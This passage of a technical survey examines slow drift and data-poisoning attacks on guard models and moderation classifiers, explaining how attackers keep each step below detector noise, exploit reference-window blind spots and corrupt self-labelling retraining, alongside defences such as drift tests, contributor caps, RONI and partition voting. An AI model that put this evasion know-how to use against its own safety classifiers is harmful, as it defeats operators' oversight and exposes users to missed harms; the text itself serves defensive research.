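Gradual change can also make self-labelling work better, which is why operators use it. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020), Kumar, Ma and Liang trained a neural network on nearly upright handwritten digits and wanted it to recognise digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Its accuracy was 33% when it labelled the rotated digits directly and retrained on its own labels, but 88% when it worked through the intermediate angles in small steps. At every step, the digits were similar enough to the previous ones for most of the labels to be right.

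They also proved a limit on how much the error can grow. In simplified form, for a linear classifier,

new error ≤ 2 / (1 − ρR) × old error + small terms

where "error" means a training loss that is at least as large as the share of mistakes. The shift ρ is the farthest any example moves between two updates, and 1/R is the margin, the distance from the boundary at which the classifier counts as confident. The result holds only if ρ is smaller than the margin. The small terms cover limited data and the error of the best possible classifier.

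The guarantee weakens quickly over many updates, because the multiplier is at least 2 even when the shift is tiny. Ignoring the small terms, an initial error of 0.1% could grow to 1.6% after four updates and to 25.6% after eight. These figures are upper limits, and the digit results show that self-labelling can do far better. But the theorem does not prove that a year of weekly self-labelled updates is safe.

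The theorem also assumes that inputs keep their true labels as they move and that a good classifier can still separate the two classes by a clear margin. These assumptions are reasonable for rotating digits, and perhaps for the slowly changing jailbreaks on which weekly self-labelling worked for Piet and colleagues. But an attacker can remove the margin on which the guarantee depends by sending inputs from the gap between harmless and harmful, while keeping the change from one update to the next as small as they like.

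Using a different model to label the data helps only when the two models make different mistakes. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes a useful way to test this for malware, in which researchers add malicious files that an attacker has disguised and vary the share labelled as harmless in training. The disguised files strengthen the new classifier if every label is right and do the most damage if every label is wrong. If an attacker adds 500 such files and the second model mislabels a fifth of them, the classifier trains on 100 wrong labels and 400 right labels that counteract them. A second model would help less if the machine labellers tend to agree, as TikTok's do.

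### One poisoned update and many

In *Rapid Poison* (2026), Huang and colleagues found that a small share of planted samples in one retraining can make a guard model block harmless inputs or miss harmful ones. This justifies screening captured attacks before training on them, but a slow drift attack works over many updates. The result leaves open whether changes too small to notice would add up, whether later honest examples would undo them, and whether each new version would pass its release test.

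Earlier evidence on other detectors is mixed. Legitimate data limit how far an attacker can move a centroid detector, but they did not stop the boiling frog attack on Abilene. A guard model's drift could be limited in the same way if staff keep adding correctly labelled attacks from the region under threat, but the model could fail as the Abilene detector did if its current version is used to label inputs as harmless.

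No one appears to have published an experiment that poisons a guard model gradually over several updates and measures the resulting drift. The longest series of updates described here, Sangfor's six versions and AdaptiveGuard's ten types of jailbreak, included attempts to evade the guard model but none to corrupt its training. A proper test would plant examples gradually over the full cycle, in which each version helps select the next one's training data, and compare the result with planting the same number all at once. It would also need an identical run without an attacker, because a guard model that learns from its own labels can drift on its own.

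## What drift detectors can and cannot see

A drift detector monitors a stream of data and raises an alarm when the data appear to have changed. Operators use these alarms to decide when to retrain a classifier. They might also use them to look for slow drift attacks, which change the data too. However, a detector may miss a patient attacker who keeps each step smaller than the random variation between batches, and an alarm does not show who caused a change.

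### Detectors that watch errors

The two main kinds of drift detector are those that track the classifier's errors and those that compare its inputs. One of the oldest and most popular of the first kind is the Drift Detection Method (DDM). After each input, DDM receives the correct label and updates the classifier's error rate, p, and the standard deviation of that rate, s = √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of inputs so far. It stores the values of p and s from when their sum was lowest, as pₘᵢₙ and sₘᵢₙ. It issues a warning when p + s exceeds pₘᵢₙ + 2sₘᵢₙ and declares drift when p + s exceeds pₘᵢₙ + 3sₘᵢₙ.

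Suppose the lowest point was an error rate of 5% after 1,000 inputs, which makes s about 0.7%. The detector then issues a warning when p + s passes 6.4% and a drift alarm when it passes 7.1%. Korycki and Krawczyk explain that the system usually starts storing recent inputs at the warning and trains a new classifier on them, which replaces the old one at the alarm.

This works only if the labels are correct and arrive in time. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which covers systems such as fraud detectors, points out that when labels come late, poisoned data can enter retraining before anyone notices. The labels that should reveal the damage may then also be corrupt. If the classifier labels its own data, the detector is useless because the classifier's predictions always match the labels.

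Failures on rare harms also barely change a guard model's overall error rate. In the earlier example of a thousand jailbreaks among a million prompts, missing every jailbreak would raise the rate by only 0.1 percentage points. An operator would have to track errors on harmful inputs separately, which requires finding enough of those inputs.

*STUDD* (Cerqueira et al., 2021) detects drift without labels by training a second model to imitate the deployed classifier. When the inputs change, the imitation gets worse, which triggers an alarm. The method detected drift in experiments on 19 data streams. But it measures how unfamiliar the inputs are, so it can miss errors when both models give the same wrong verdict.

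Even with correct labels, errors are an imperfect sign of drift. According to *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages* (2024), a real change may not show up in the errors of a model that is too simple, while a different mix of classes can alter the error rate even though no correct label has changed. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer conclude in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) that watching a model's errors is generally unsuitable for monitoring change. That conclusion is fair if the goal is to detect every change. But an operator of a safety classifier mainly wants to know whether it is missing more harm, and errors are the right measure of that if the labels are trustworthy.

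### Detectors that compare windows

The other family of detectors needs no labels. Each one takes a reference window of past inputs and a window of recent ones, turns each input into one or more numbers, and measures how much the two sets of numbers differ. It raises an alarm if the difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is a common measure of drift in a single number, such as a classifier's score. It is the largest gap, at any value, between the share of reference posts and the share of recent posts that fall below that value. If 60% of the reference posts and 68% of the recent posts score below 0.3, and no other value gives a larger gap, the statistic is 0.08. With 200 posts in each window, chance alone produces a gap of about 0.14 or more once in twenty comparisons, so 0.08 would not cause an alarm.

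For embeddings, many detectors use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of inputs within each window with their similarity across the two windows. The detector can then shuffle the inputs between the windows thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the windows differ at least as much as the real ones, and a low p-value suggests drift.

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) points out that window comparisons detect only changes in the inputs. If spammers report their usual messages as "not spam", they corrupt the labels but the messages look the same as before, so a detector that compares messages finds no change.

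### How the reference window decides what shows

Suppose an attack shifts the average score of incoming posts by 0.1 standard deviations per window of 200 posts. The difference between the means of two such windows varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(2/200) = 0.1 in the same units. The test statistic is the observed difference divided by this figure, so it is about 1 for consecutive windows, well below the 3 that an operator who wants few false alarms might require.

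The table shows the expected statistic for three kinds of reference window. The growing window starts with 200 posts from before the attack and adds each later window once the detector has checked it.

| Windows since the drift began | Previous window as reference | Growing reference | Fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 7.4 | 10 |

When each window is compared with the previous one, the statistic stays at about 1 however far the scores have moved in total. It would exceed 3 by chance in about 2% of comparisons, but an operator could easily mistake these occasional alarms for false ones. Comparing each window with a fixed reference makes the accumulated change obvious. A growing reference also works, but it includes some of the attacker's data and so shifts partway with the attack.

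An operator can also use a cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations instead of judging each window separately. The test keeps a running total S and updates it after every window:

new S = max(0, old S + z − k)

Here z is how far the window's mean lies above a baseline, in standard errors, and k is an allowance for noise. The test raises an alarm when S passes a limit. In the example, if the baseline is known accurately, the first three windows have z values of about 1.4, 2.8 and 4.2. With k = 0.5, S reaches 0.9, then 3.2, then 7.0, so a limit of 5 triggers an alarm at the third window.

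The test is most useful for a small shift that persists. If the scores moved by 0.05 standard deviations and stayed there, z would average only 0.7, and a test of single windows would rarely detect the change. The running total would grow by about 0.2 per window and pass 5 within about 25 windows. An attacker can avoid detection by keeping z below k, but with a fixed baseline that limits the total shift to 0.035 standard deviations. If the operator keeps recalculating the baseline from recent data, the limit applies only to each step.

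Ordinary change also accumulates against a fixed reference. If ordinary posts drift by 0.02 standard deviations per window, the comparison with the fixed reference reaches 3 after 15 windows without any attacker. The operator must then either ignore the alarms or replace the reference.

The example also assumes an attacker with enough influence to move the average of all posts considerably. Someone who writes 1% of the posts, each scoring three standard deviations from the ordinary average, moves the overall average by only 0.03 standard deviations. Even against a fixed reference, the detector would need windows of 20,000 posts to reach a statistic of 3. Monitoring each topic or language separately makes a concentrated attack easier to detect, but an operator who monitors a thousand groups with a limit of 3 in either direction should expect about three false alarms per round.

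### What each window scheme misses in theory

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out which changes would escape a two-window detector that had unlimited data and therefore no sampling noise. Suppose the traffic is a mixture of two distributions, and f(t) is the share that comes from one of them at time t. If inputs arrive at a steady rate, the detector misses the change exactly when

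average of f over one window = average of f over the other

for every pair of windows it compares. This holds for any measure that can distinguish all different distributions, so a better measure of that kind does not remove these blind spots. They depend only on the choice of windows:

| Reference window | Changes the detector misses |
|---|---|
| Sliding, as long as the recent window | Patterns that repeat once per window length |
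| Fixed | Patterns that, after the reference period, repeat once per length of the recent window and have the same average as the reference |
| Growing | Changes during the initial reference period, if traffic then stays constant at that period's average |

For example, a detector that compares each week with the one before would miss a burst of spam every Monday. A steady trend does not appear in the table. With unlimited data, even sliding windows would detect it, because each window's average would differ from the previous one's. In the worked example, sliding windows miss the drift only because 200 posts are too few to distinguish it from noise.

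Larger windows help because they reduce noise and capture more movement between the windows. With about 416 posts in each, the sliding comparison would reach 3. But the attacker can slow down, and each time they halve the speed, the windows must be about 1.6 times as large to reach 3 again, so the operator has to wait longer to fill them.

Hinder and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial streams of 1,000 points designed to exploit particular windows. They used MMD with 2,500 shuffles, recent windows of 100 points and 500 runs per setting, and recorded the smallest p-value in each stream. For a stream that repeated every 100 points, the smallest p-value with sliding windows was between 0.27 and 0.39 in the middle 80% of runs, far too high to raise an alarm. A fixed reference of 100 points also failed to detect the drift, but a fixed reference of 150 points and a growing reference both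 detected it. The results matched the theory in all but one case.

A combination of detectors misses only the changes that all of them miss. Sliding and growing references complement each other because a pattern that keeps repeating and eventually becomes constant must have been constant all along. With unlimited data, the pair would miss nothing. In the tests, sliding windows caught every stream designed to escape a growing reference, and a growing reference caught the one stream designed to escape sliding windows. With limited data, a slow enough change can still escape both for a while.

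The theorem also assumes that the detector makes a new comparison after every input. If the detector waits for a whole batch, changes inside the batch can cancel out. Some detectors also use measures that cannot distinguish all distributions. For example, a detector that applies the KS test to each feature separately misses a change in how features occur together, such as two ordinary phrases that start to appear in the same message.

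### Detectors designed for an attacker

Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two kinds of adversarial drift. In instance-based poisoning, the attacker adds separate corrupted examples, such as inputs with the wrong label. These interfere with the classifier's adaptation to real change but do not cause a false drift alarm. In concept-based poisoning, the examples form a coherent group that looks like a genuine new concept. The group can cause a false alarm that makes the classifier adapt to the attacker's data, or it can contradict a real change and cancel the adaptation. Both kinds can also waste the time of the people who label unusual inputs.

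A slow drift attack doesn't fit neatly into either category. Its examples are coherent, but the attacker tries to avoid triggering an alarm, at least until retraining has shifted the classifier.

Their own detector is a small neural network, a restricted Boltzmann machine, that learns to reconstruct inputs and their labels. It calculates the average reconstruction error for each small batch and fits a trend to these errors. The detector declares drift when the earlier trend no longer helps to predict the later one. It resists poisoning by limiting how much extreme examples can influence its training and by switching off input features that appear corrupted.

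Korycki and Krawczyk compared the new detector with five existing ones on 12 streams of between one million and 9.6 million items. They poisoned the streams by either giving wrong labels to 5% to 25% of the items or inserting 10 to 100 artificial concepts of 250 items each. Each detector controlled when a classifier of the same type adapted. As the poisoning increased, accuracy often fell towards chance with the existing detectors, but with the new one it never dropped sharply under wrong labels, even at 25%. The new detector's limit on extreme examples helped more against separate wrong labels, and its model of corrupted features helped more against artificial concepts.

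The size of the new detector's advantage is harder to judge because the summary measure, relative loss of robustness, is reported inconsistently. Its formula gives the share of accuracy lost to poisoning, so lower values should be better, but the published tables present higher values as better and show the new detector with the highest. The accuracy curves are therefore better evidence. Neither kind of poison tested moved gradually from accepted inputs towards harmful ones. The new detector may also share ANTIDOTE's weakness against attackers who avoid extreme data.

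Sethi and Kantardzic's Predict-Detect system divides the input features between two classifiers, giving each some of the most informative ones. Users see the verdicts of one classifier. The other stays hidden, and the system tracks how often the two disagree. An attacker can probe the visible classifier and learn to imitate harmless inputs on its features, but probing does not reveal which other features matter. Successful attacks therefore tend to evade only the visible classifier, which makes the two disagree more often.

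If the rate of disagreement moves more than three standard deviations from its normal level, the system requests labels for the next 500 or 1,000 inputs. It retrains both classifiers only if accuracy on those labeled inputs has fallen significantly.

Researchers tested the Predict-Detect drift detector against simulated attackers on four datasets, including phishing pages and mouse movements recorded from people and bots. The attackers probed the classifier and kept only the inputs most likely to succeed. An earlier detector, MD3, counts inputs close to the decision boundary. It missed the attack on all four datasets because the attackers' inputs stayed away from the boundary. Predict-Detect found every attack while using labels for 2.5% to 5% of the stream. After five successive attacks on the phishing data, average accuracy was 51% without updates, 62% with MD3, 93% to 95% with Predict-Detect,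 and 96% with a detector that received every label.

These were evasion attacks, and half of the traffic in the main tests was malicious. If harmful inputs were rare, disagreements about them would have much less effect on the overall disagreement rate. Poisoning would be a harder test, because false labels could move both classifiers in the same direction without making them disagree. An operator could reduce this risk by training the hidden classifier only on carefully checked data. For a moderation filter, one classifier might take the post as input and the other the account's history.

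### Malware classifiers paired with drift detectors

Yang, Lie and Papernot provide the most direct evidence on attacks against a classifier and a drift detector together. In their experiments, a neural network classifies files as malware or harmless, and a drift detector ranks them by how unusual they are. Human analysts inspect the 500 most unusual files and block any malware they find. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malicious file harmless and the detector does not rank it among those 500.

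The study tested two detectors, CADE and Transcendent. CADE uses an autoencoder to place files of the same class close together and measures how far a new file lies from the centre of each class. Transcendent, in the version tested, measures how typical a file is of its predicted class, based on the file's distance from a decision boundary. The attacker knew 10% of the training files and built substitute models from them.

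Larger changes to the malware generally worked better against the classifier alone. On a dataset of Windows files, one attack's success rate rose from 78% with the smallest permitted change to 100% with the two largest. But against the classifier and CADE together, enlarging an already big change could lower the success rate. The altered files had such unusual features that CADE placed them far from the centre of the harmless class, and analysts would have inspected them.

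Transcendent rated a file as typical if it was far from the boundary, even when it was also far from the harmless centre. Attacks designed to raise the classifier's confidence therefore worked better against Transcendent than against CADE. When Transcendent used the malware classifier's own internal representation instead of an autoencoder's, the joint attacks on the Windows files succeeded much more often. This suggests that a detector using the classifier's representation has some of the classifier's weaknesses.

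The researchers also tried backdoor poisoning, planting a pattern in harmless files that kept their correct labels. With 100 poisoned files added to a training set of more than 22,000 Windows files, the attack had a 100% success rate against the classifier alone. When the classifier was paired with a drift detector that used an autoencoder, adding more poisoned files could lower the success rate. The autoencoder had to represent the poisoned files distinctly to reconstruct them, and there was too little space near the centre of the harmless files, so it placed them farther out.

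An attack strong enough to fool the classifier may also trigger the detector, but mainly when it uses large changes and large doses, which a slow attacker would avoid. Yang and colleagues poisoned the models in a single retraining, so they did not test whether small doses over many updates could shift both the classifier and the detector.

Attackers can also try to keep drift low from the start. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, altered malware features to fool a classifier while penalising large changes. They used the KS statistic to compare the classifier's scores for the original and altered malware. With a small permitted change, the statistic was 0.018 for the basic attack and 0.012 when they penalised distance from the original features. Neither attack triggered any of their drift measures.

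However, those attacks achieved very little. A KS statistic of 0.012 means that the share of malware below any threshold changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, so hardly any additional malware could have got through. Allowing larger changes made the attack more successful but also increased the drift, so an attacker with a single round of evasion has to choose between success and low drift. Poisoning over many updates could weaken that trade-off if each step moved the classifier without triggering the detector, and the detector then treated the result as normal.

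### After the alarm

A drift alarm means only that the windows of data being compared differ. Gower-Winter and colleagues note that operators can rarely verify whether the underlying process has changed, and that an alarm gives little information about how. They also question whether better accuracy after an alarm proves that the detector worked. Detectors that raise more alarms tend to do better in benchmarks, probably because they trigger more retraining. In their tests on 11 data streams, ordinary methods without a drift detector often performed better than methods with one. Frequent retraining also gives an attacker more opportunities to influence the classifier.

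In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) found that retraining only when a drift detector raised an alarm was nearly as accurate as retraining on every batch, and concluded that operators could easily automate the whole process. But they tested models that distinguish one malware family from another, and did not include an attacker. Each new model learned the changing family from 30 recent files, and one of the three detectors compared each batch only with the previous one. An attacker who could influence those batches would have considerable control over the next model.

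A drift detector may even help an attacker poison the training data. In the system that Yang and colleagues studied, the files that looked most unusual went into the next training set. This is a sensible way to learn about new software, but an attacker's files could enter training because the detector flagged them. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) acknowledges that fake data could skew this kind of retraining, but also cites evidence that careful selection of files for labelling can make poisoning harder.

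Resetting the reference after each alarm also lets drift accumulate, even if the detector flags every stage of the attack. In the worked example, a detector with a fixed reference raises an alarm after three windows, when the scores have moved by 0.3 standard deviations. If the system then retrains on recent data and adopts the latest window as its reference, the next alarm comes three windows later. After ten alarms, the scores have moved by three standard deviations. Sangfor's recomputed novelty threshold carries a similar risk, although the company's staff confirm each threat before an update.

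Keeping the original reference data and recording the total change since then would show that the ten alarms are part of one larger shift. Someone could then investigate which accounts, topics or labels produced it. If thousands of established accounts suddenly take an interest in a news story, the explanation is probably innocent, but the same change is suspicious if the accounts all opened in one week. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because an attacker can hijack established accounts.

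Retraining can repair the classifier or complete the attack, depending mostly on whether people or the classifier itself labelled the recent data. Comparing windows of traffic cannot show which has happened, but testing the new version on fixed labelled examples can show whether it has started to accept known harmful inputs.

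## Limiting what enters training and how far one update can move the classifier

After a drift alarm, the operator still has to work out who caused the change. Several other defences act earlier and don't require identifying an attacker. Operators can limit how much each user contributes, filter the contributions, restrict how much any one example can affect the classifier, or have a person approve each update. They can also use a classifier that doesn't learn from traffic.

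### Limits on each contributor

Bursztein suggests either capping the number of training examples each user can contribute or giving each example less weight as the user contributes more. Suppose 20,000 honest users contribute five examples each between updates, while an attacker has ten accounts that contribute 1,000 each. The attacker then supplies 10,000 of 110,000 examples, or 9.1%. The table shows how each rule changes that share.

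| Rule | Attacker's share with 10 accounts | Accounts needed to restore 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 9.1% | 10 |
| At most 5 examples per user | 0.05% | 2,000 |
| A user's kth example has weight 1/k | 0.16% | about 610 |

The cap is very effective against an attacker with ten accounts. For a centroid detector, it would lower the upper limit on average displacement from 0.1 radii to 0.0005. But 2,000 accounts are not many for a spammer, and the defendants in the Hotmail case allegedly had millions. Bursztein says that industry-wide rate limits are a major reason for the black market in accounts and IP addresses. A patient attacker can collect accounts gradually, let them age, and use the same ones at every update. A lifetime cap would force the attacker to keep finding new accounts, but it would also exclude honest long-time users from training.

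Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* shows how much the share of poisoned data needed for an attack can vary. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky poisoned the training data of one of its own spam models to make the model quarantine all email from a chosen company. This took about 5% poisoned data, or five million messages in a training set of 100 million, which monitoring would probably have noticed. When the researchers added a timestamp that matched the model's release date, 0.1% was enough. A limit that keeps any attacker below 1% would stop the first attack but not the second. Securelist also warns that a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, can send poisoned email from many addresses to get around limits on each source.

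Caps can discard useful reports even when nobody is attacking. The users who report the most may be the first to notice a new scam, and a cap excludes most of what they submit.

### Testing each example before training on it

Nelson and colleagues, whose dictionary attack made SpamBayes block legitimate mail, proposed a defense called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). It measures the damage a candidate email would do before SpamBayes learns from it. The researchers drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the existing mail, trained SpamBayes with and without the candidate, and compared its mistakes on the test messages. They did this five times with new samples and rejected the candidate if the average damage was large.

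A test of the Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) defence used 120 ordinary spam messages and seven kinds of dictionary email, with 15 repetitions of each. Every dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages that SpamBayes classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these values caught every dictionary email without rejecting any ordinary spam. But RONI could not recognise the focused attack, because that attack targets one future email that is not among the test messages.

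A slow drift attacker can exploit the same gap by targeting a kind of harm that the test examples don't cover. Even if they do cover it, a single training example from the attacker may do too little damage to measure. A dictionary email contained tens of thousands of words and was one of only 21 training messages, whereas one ordinary post among 100,000 will rarely change any verdict.

Suppose a filter blocks everything that scores above 0.8, a scam in the test set scores 0.85, and each poisoned example lowers that score by 0.001. RONI would accept all of the first 50, because 49 don't change the verdict and the 50th causes only one error, fewer than some ordinary spam caused when SpamBayes trained on it.

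Testing the 50 examples together would show their combined effect more clearly, but the operator would have to know which examples belong together. An attacker who spreads them over many accounts and months makes this difficult. RONI also takes a lot of computation, since five trials require ten training runs per candidate. That is manageable for a filter that counts words in 20 messages, but not for a large neural network.

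RONI can also reject legitimate data. After a platform changes its guidelines, correct new labels contradict the old labels in the test set, so training on them lowers the classifier's test score. The operator has to relabel the test examples before the classifier can learn the new rule.

### Votes among models from different periods

An operator can also check whether models trained at other times classify the data as normal, instead of measuring the damage the data do. In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues tested this on 500 hours of traffic to three web servers. They assumed that any one attack appears only in short periods, so most models would never have learned it.

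The researchers divided the first 300 hours into three-hour slices and trained a small anomaly detector on each. These 100 detectors voted on whether each packet (a small unit of network data) from the next 100 hours was abnormal. The researchers removed any packet whose share of abnormal votes exceeded a threshold V. They trained the final detector on the remaining packets and tested it on the last 100 hours.

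Without this cleaning, a detector called Anagram caught none of the attacks in the test, because it had learned to treat similar attacks as normal traffic. With cleaning, it caught all of them, with a false positive rate of at most 0.34%. Cleaning also raised the detection rate of another detector, Payl, from between 0% and 64% to between 61% and 87%, depending on the server.

The method fails if an attack is present all the time. When Cretu and colleagues put one attack into every slice and into the data to be cleaned, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. The false positive rate did not rise, so an operator watching for false alarms would not have noticed the drop. The researchers proposed that several sites share models of abnormal traffic, so that an attacker would have to poison all the sites at once.

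The vote should be harder to pass for an attack that changes gradually than for one that stays the same, because models from early slices were not trained on the later steps. But those models were not trained on new honest traffic either. With V = 0.35, a packet survives only if at least 65 of the 100 models accept it. If the operator kept replacing the oldest slice, a new kind of harmless request would have to appear for about 195 hours, or eight days, before the final detector could learn it. An attacker who repeated each step for eight days would also get through.

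### Separate models and a provable limit

Partition methods limit the effect of poisoned data that filters fail to keep out of training. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k separate parts and trains a classifier on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example, so an attacker cannot change where other people's data goes. A majority vote of the classifiers then determines each verdict.

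Adding or removing one training example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote. This gives a certificate, a proven number of changes that cannot alter the verdict on a particular input. Apart from a small adjustment for ties, it is

certificate = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

If 101 classifiers vote on a scam, and 80 label it harmful and 21 label it acceptable, the certificate is 29. Even if 29 poisoned examples each reversed a vote, the majority would still label it harmful, 51 to 50. Altering an existing example counts as two changes because it removes the original and adds a new version.

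On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed training examples. On CIFAR-10, a harder collection of photographs, they could certify half of the test images against only nine such changes to a training set of 50,000 images.

The certificate depends on how many changes are in the current training data, not on when they arrived, so spreading poison over many updates does not weaken it. But an attacker who adds one example a week to the 101-classifier system would exceed the certificate in week 30, unless the operator had discarded some of the earlier examples. The proof also assumes that poisoned examples do not change the rest of the training data. In a self-labelling system, one poisoned example could make the current version mislabel many honest inputs, and those mislabelled inputs would then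 spread across all the parts at the next update.

Adding training data makes a classifier more resistant to poisoning, but it helps less for rare harms. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the best learner needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, a training set of N examples can tolerate at most roughly N/n poisoned ones. Partition voting comes within a constant factor of that limit. If a classifier needs 20,000 examples of ordinary traffic to learn to recognise some rare harm, a training set of 100,000 might protect its verdicts on that harm against only about five poisoned examples.

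Partitioning takes less training time than its design suggests, but it slows classification. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, made each network smaller as the number of networks grew. Training 16 small networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for one large network. Classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds instead of 14, and that slowdown applies to every input a filter checks.

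Researchers have since improved the guarantees. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses examples in more than one part to estimate the worst case more finely. Levine and Feizi had assumed that one bad example can always reverse a classifier's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many false labels each classifier can withstand. On CIFAR-10, ten parts with these calculations certified up to 26.5% more false labels for the median image than 1,000 parts without them. The main results are for an idealised, infinitely wide network and cover false labels but not poisoned content.

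Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extend the vote to models that write text. They certify that an attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output, and in one test on AI agents the guarantee held with up to 0.5% of the training data altered. This could suit a guard model that writes its verdict as text, but running many language models for each prompt is slow, which the researchers call an open problem. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, add random noise and train on random subsets of the data. Their certificates can account for both how many examples an attacker alters and how much each one is altered, which could help against poison that differs only slightly from honest data.

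### Limits on when an attack began and how long it lasted

A defense that tolerates only a limited number of poisoned examples gives little protection if an attacker can make as many as they like. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, measure attacks by time instead. An attack's earliness is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last. Wang and Feizi assume the attacker can add or remove any amount of data but cannot falsify the dates, which is realistic if the platform records when each post arrived.

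One defence trains a new classifier each period and takes a majority vote among the latest k. Suppose the period is a month, k is 24, and every classifier would call an input harmful if there were no attack. An attack that began within the last 11 months can have affected at most 11 classifiers, so the other 13 still form a majority, however much data the attacker added. An attack that has run for 13 months could control the majority. If each classifier trains on three months of data instead of one, a single poisoned month affects three classifiers, so the vote is guaranteed to withstand only shorter attacks.

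Wang and Feizi tested this by classifying 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. With 24 monthly classifiers, the system classified a sizable share of headlines correctly and could guarantee those verdicts against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Overall accuracy fell only slightly. The system can also require little extra computation, because the operator trains one classifier a month and all 24 can share the same frozen language model.

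The guarantee is weakest against a slow drift attacker, who may be willing to continue an attack for more than a year. It is also pessimistic, because it treats a classifier that has learned from even a little poisoned data as fully under the attacker's control. In a real attack that grows gradually, the early classifiers might still vote correctly.

Wang and Feizi's proof covers any data added during the attack, including data the attacker chose after watching each new version of the model. This weakens the objection in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) that their attacker prepares all the poison at once and does not react to the model. Self-labelling is again a more serious gap. If a poisoned classifier labels honest posts after the attacker has stopped, its false labels fall outside the attack period, so the attack effectively continues after that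 period ends.

### Limits on the size of an update

An operator can also restrict how far the classifier moves at each update. A simple limit may slow adaptation to honest traffic more than it slows an attack. If honest traffic shifts by half a radius, a centroid detector limited to 0.02 radii a week needs 25 weeks to follow it. An attacker who supplies enough of the training data needs nine weeks to move the same detector 0.179 radii, the distance to the farthest exploit in Kloft and Laskov's test.

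Neural networks can have a softer limit. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study models that choose each new version by minimising, in simplified form,

loss on the new data + (H/2) × (distance from the previous version)²

A larger H keeps the new version closer to the old one. In the full theory, H is a matrix, so it can restrict some kinds of movement more than others.

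Hu and Duan proved that this cannot solve the problem in general. For some learning tasks, no choice of H guarantees that the model approaches the right answer if an attacker poisons a constant fraction of updates and shifts the data consistently. This is true even if each poisoned update is limited in size and the honest data never change. The poison looks statistically the same as a legitimate shift, so any H that blocks one also blocks the other. The theorem concerns attacks that reduce overall accuracy, but the argument applies equally to an attacker who shifts a filter towards accepting one kind of harm.

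Their results are better when the attacker poisons only a few updates. They compare the last two changes to the model in a way that removes the influence of earlier versions. If the result is much larger than the recent average, they discard both updates, because they cannot tell which one was poisoned. In tests on two image collections, they poisoned 10 of 100 updates and detected all 10. On one collection, the attack was not clearly visible in the model's accuracy. But an attacker who poisons every update would also raise the recent average, and discarding every suspicious update would then leave no data to train on.

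Bose and colleagues assume that the attack continues and that the attacker supplies a fixed share of the data and sees every version of the model. They derive an upper limit on the model's average loss under this attack and use it to choose how fast the model should learn. So far, this works for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, including one that scores text with features from a frozen language model. Many simple filters have that form, but a guard model whose developers retrain the whole network does not.

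### Human confirmation before an update

A person can sometimes judge whether a change is right, which none of these methods can do. Sangfor's staff need only about two hours to confirm a threat, because they do not check every training example. If TikTok's reviewers checked each of the 200,000 videos that its large model labels every day, at 30 seconds per video, they would need about 1,700 hours a day. Cretu and colleagues had also ruled out manual cleaning for their much simpler web traffic.

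Kaspersky's spam system quarantines suspicious email while experts and automatic services write new detection rules, then scans the email again. According to Securelist, the quarantine must be accurate because every mistake delays legitimate mail. A chatbot can't hold prompts for hours, but an operator can hold back training data more easily because no user is waiting for it. The drawback is that the classifier keeps missing a new attack until somebody approves the update.

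A patient attacker can also get past a reviewer by making each borderline post only slightly worse than the last one the reviewer approved, so that every decision may look consistent. It would help to show reviewers examples from a year ago next to the new ones and ask whether the whole change is acceptable.

Operators have good reason to automate this work. In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues note that anomaly detectors often need an expert to adjust them and provide clean training data, and they study what happens when software does this instead. But each step automated for a safety classifier gives people one fewer chance to notice a slow attack.

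### Classifiers that read a written policy

Some classifiers can apply a new rule without learning it from examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reads a written policy along with the content it judges, so the operator can change the policy by editing the text instead of retraining the model.

If the operator never trains the model on traffic, attackers can't use fake accounts or false reports to move it through its training data. The policy is also much easier to inspect than a neural network's weights, because someone can compare this year's version with last year's line by line and see every exception staff have added.

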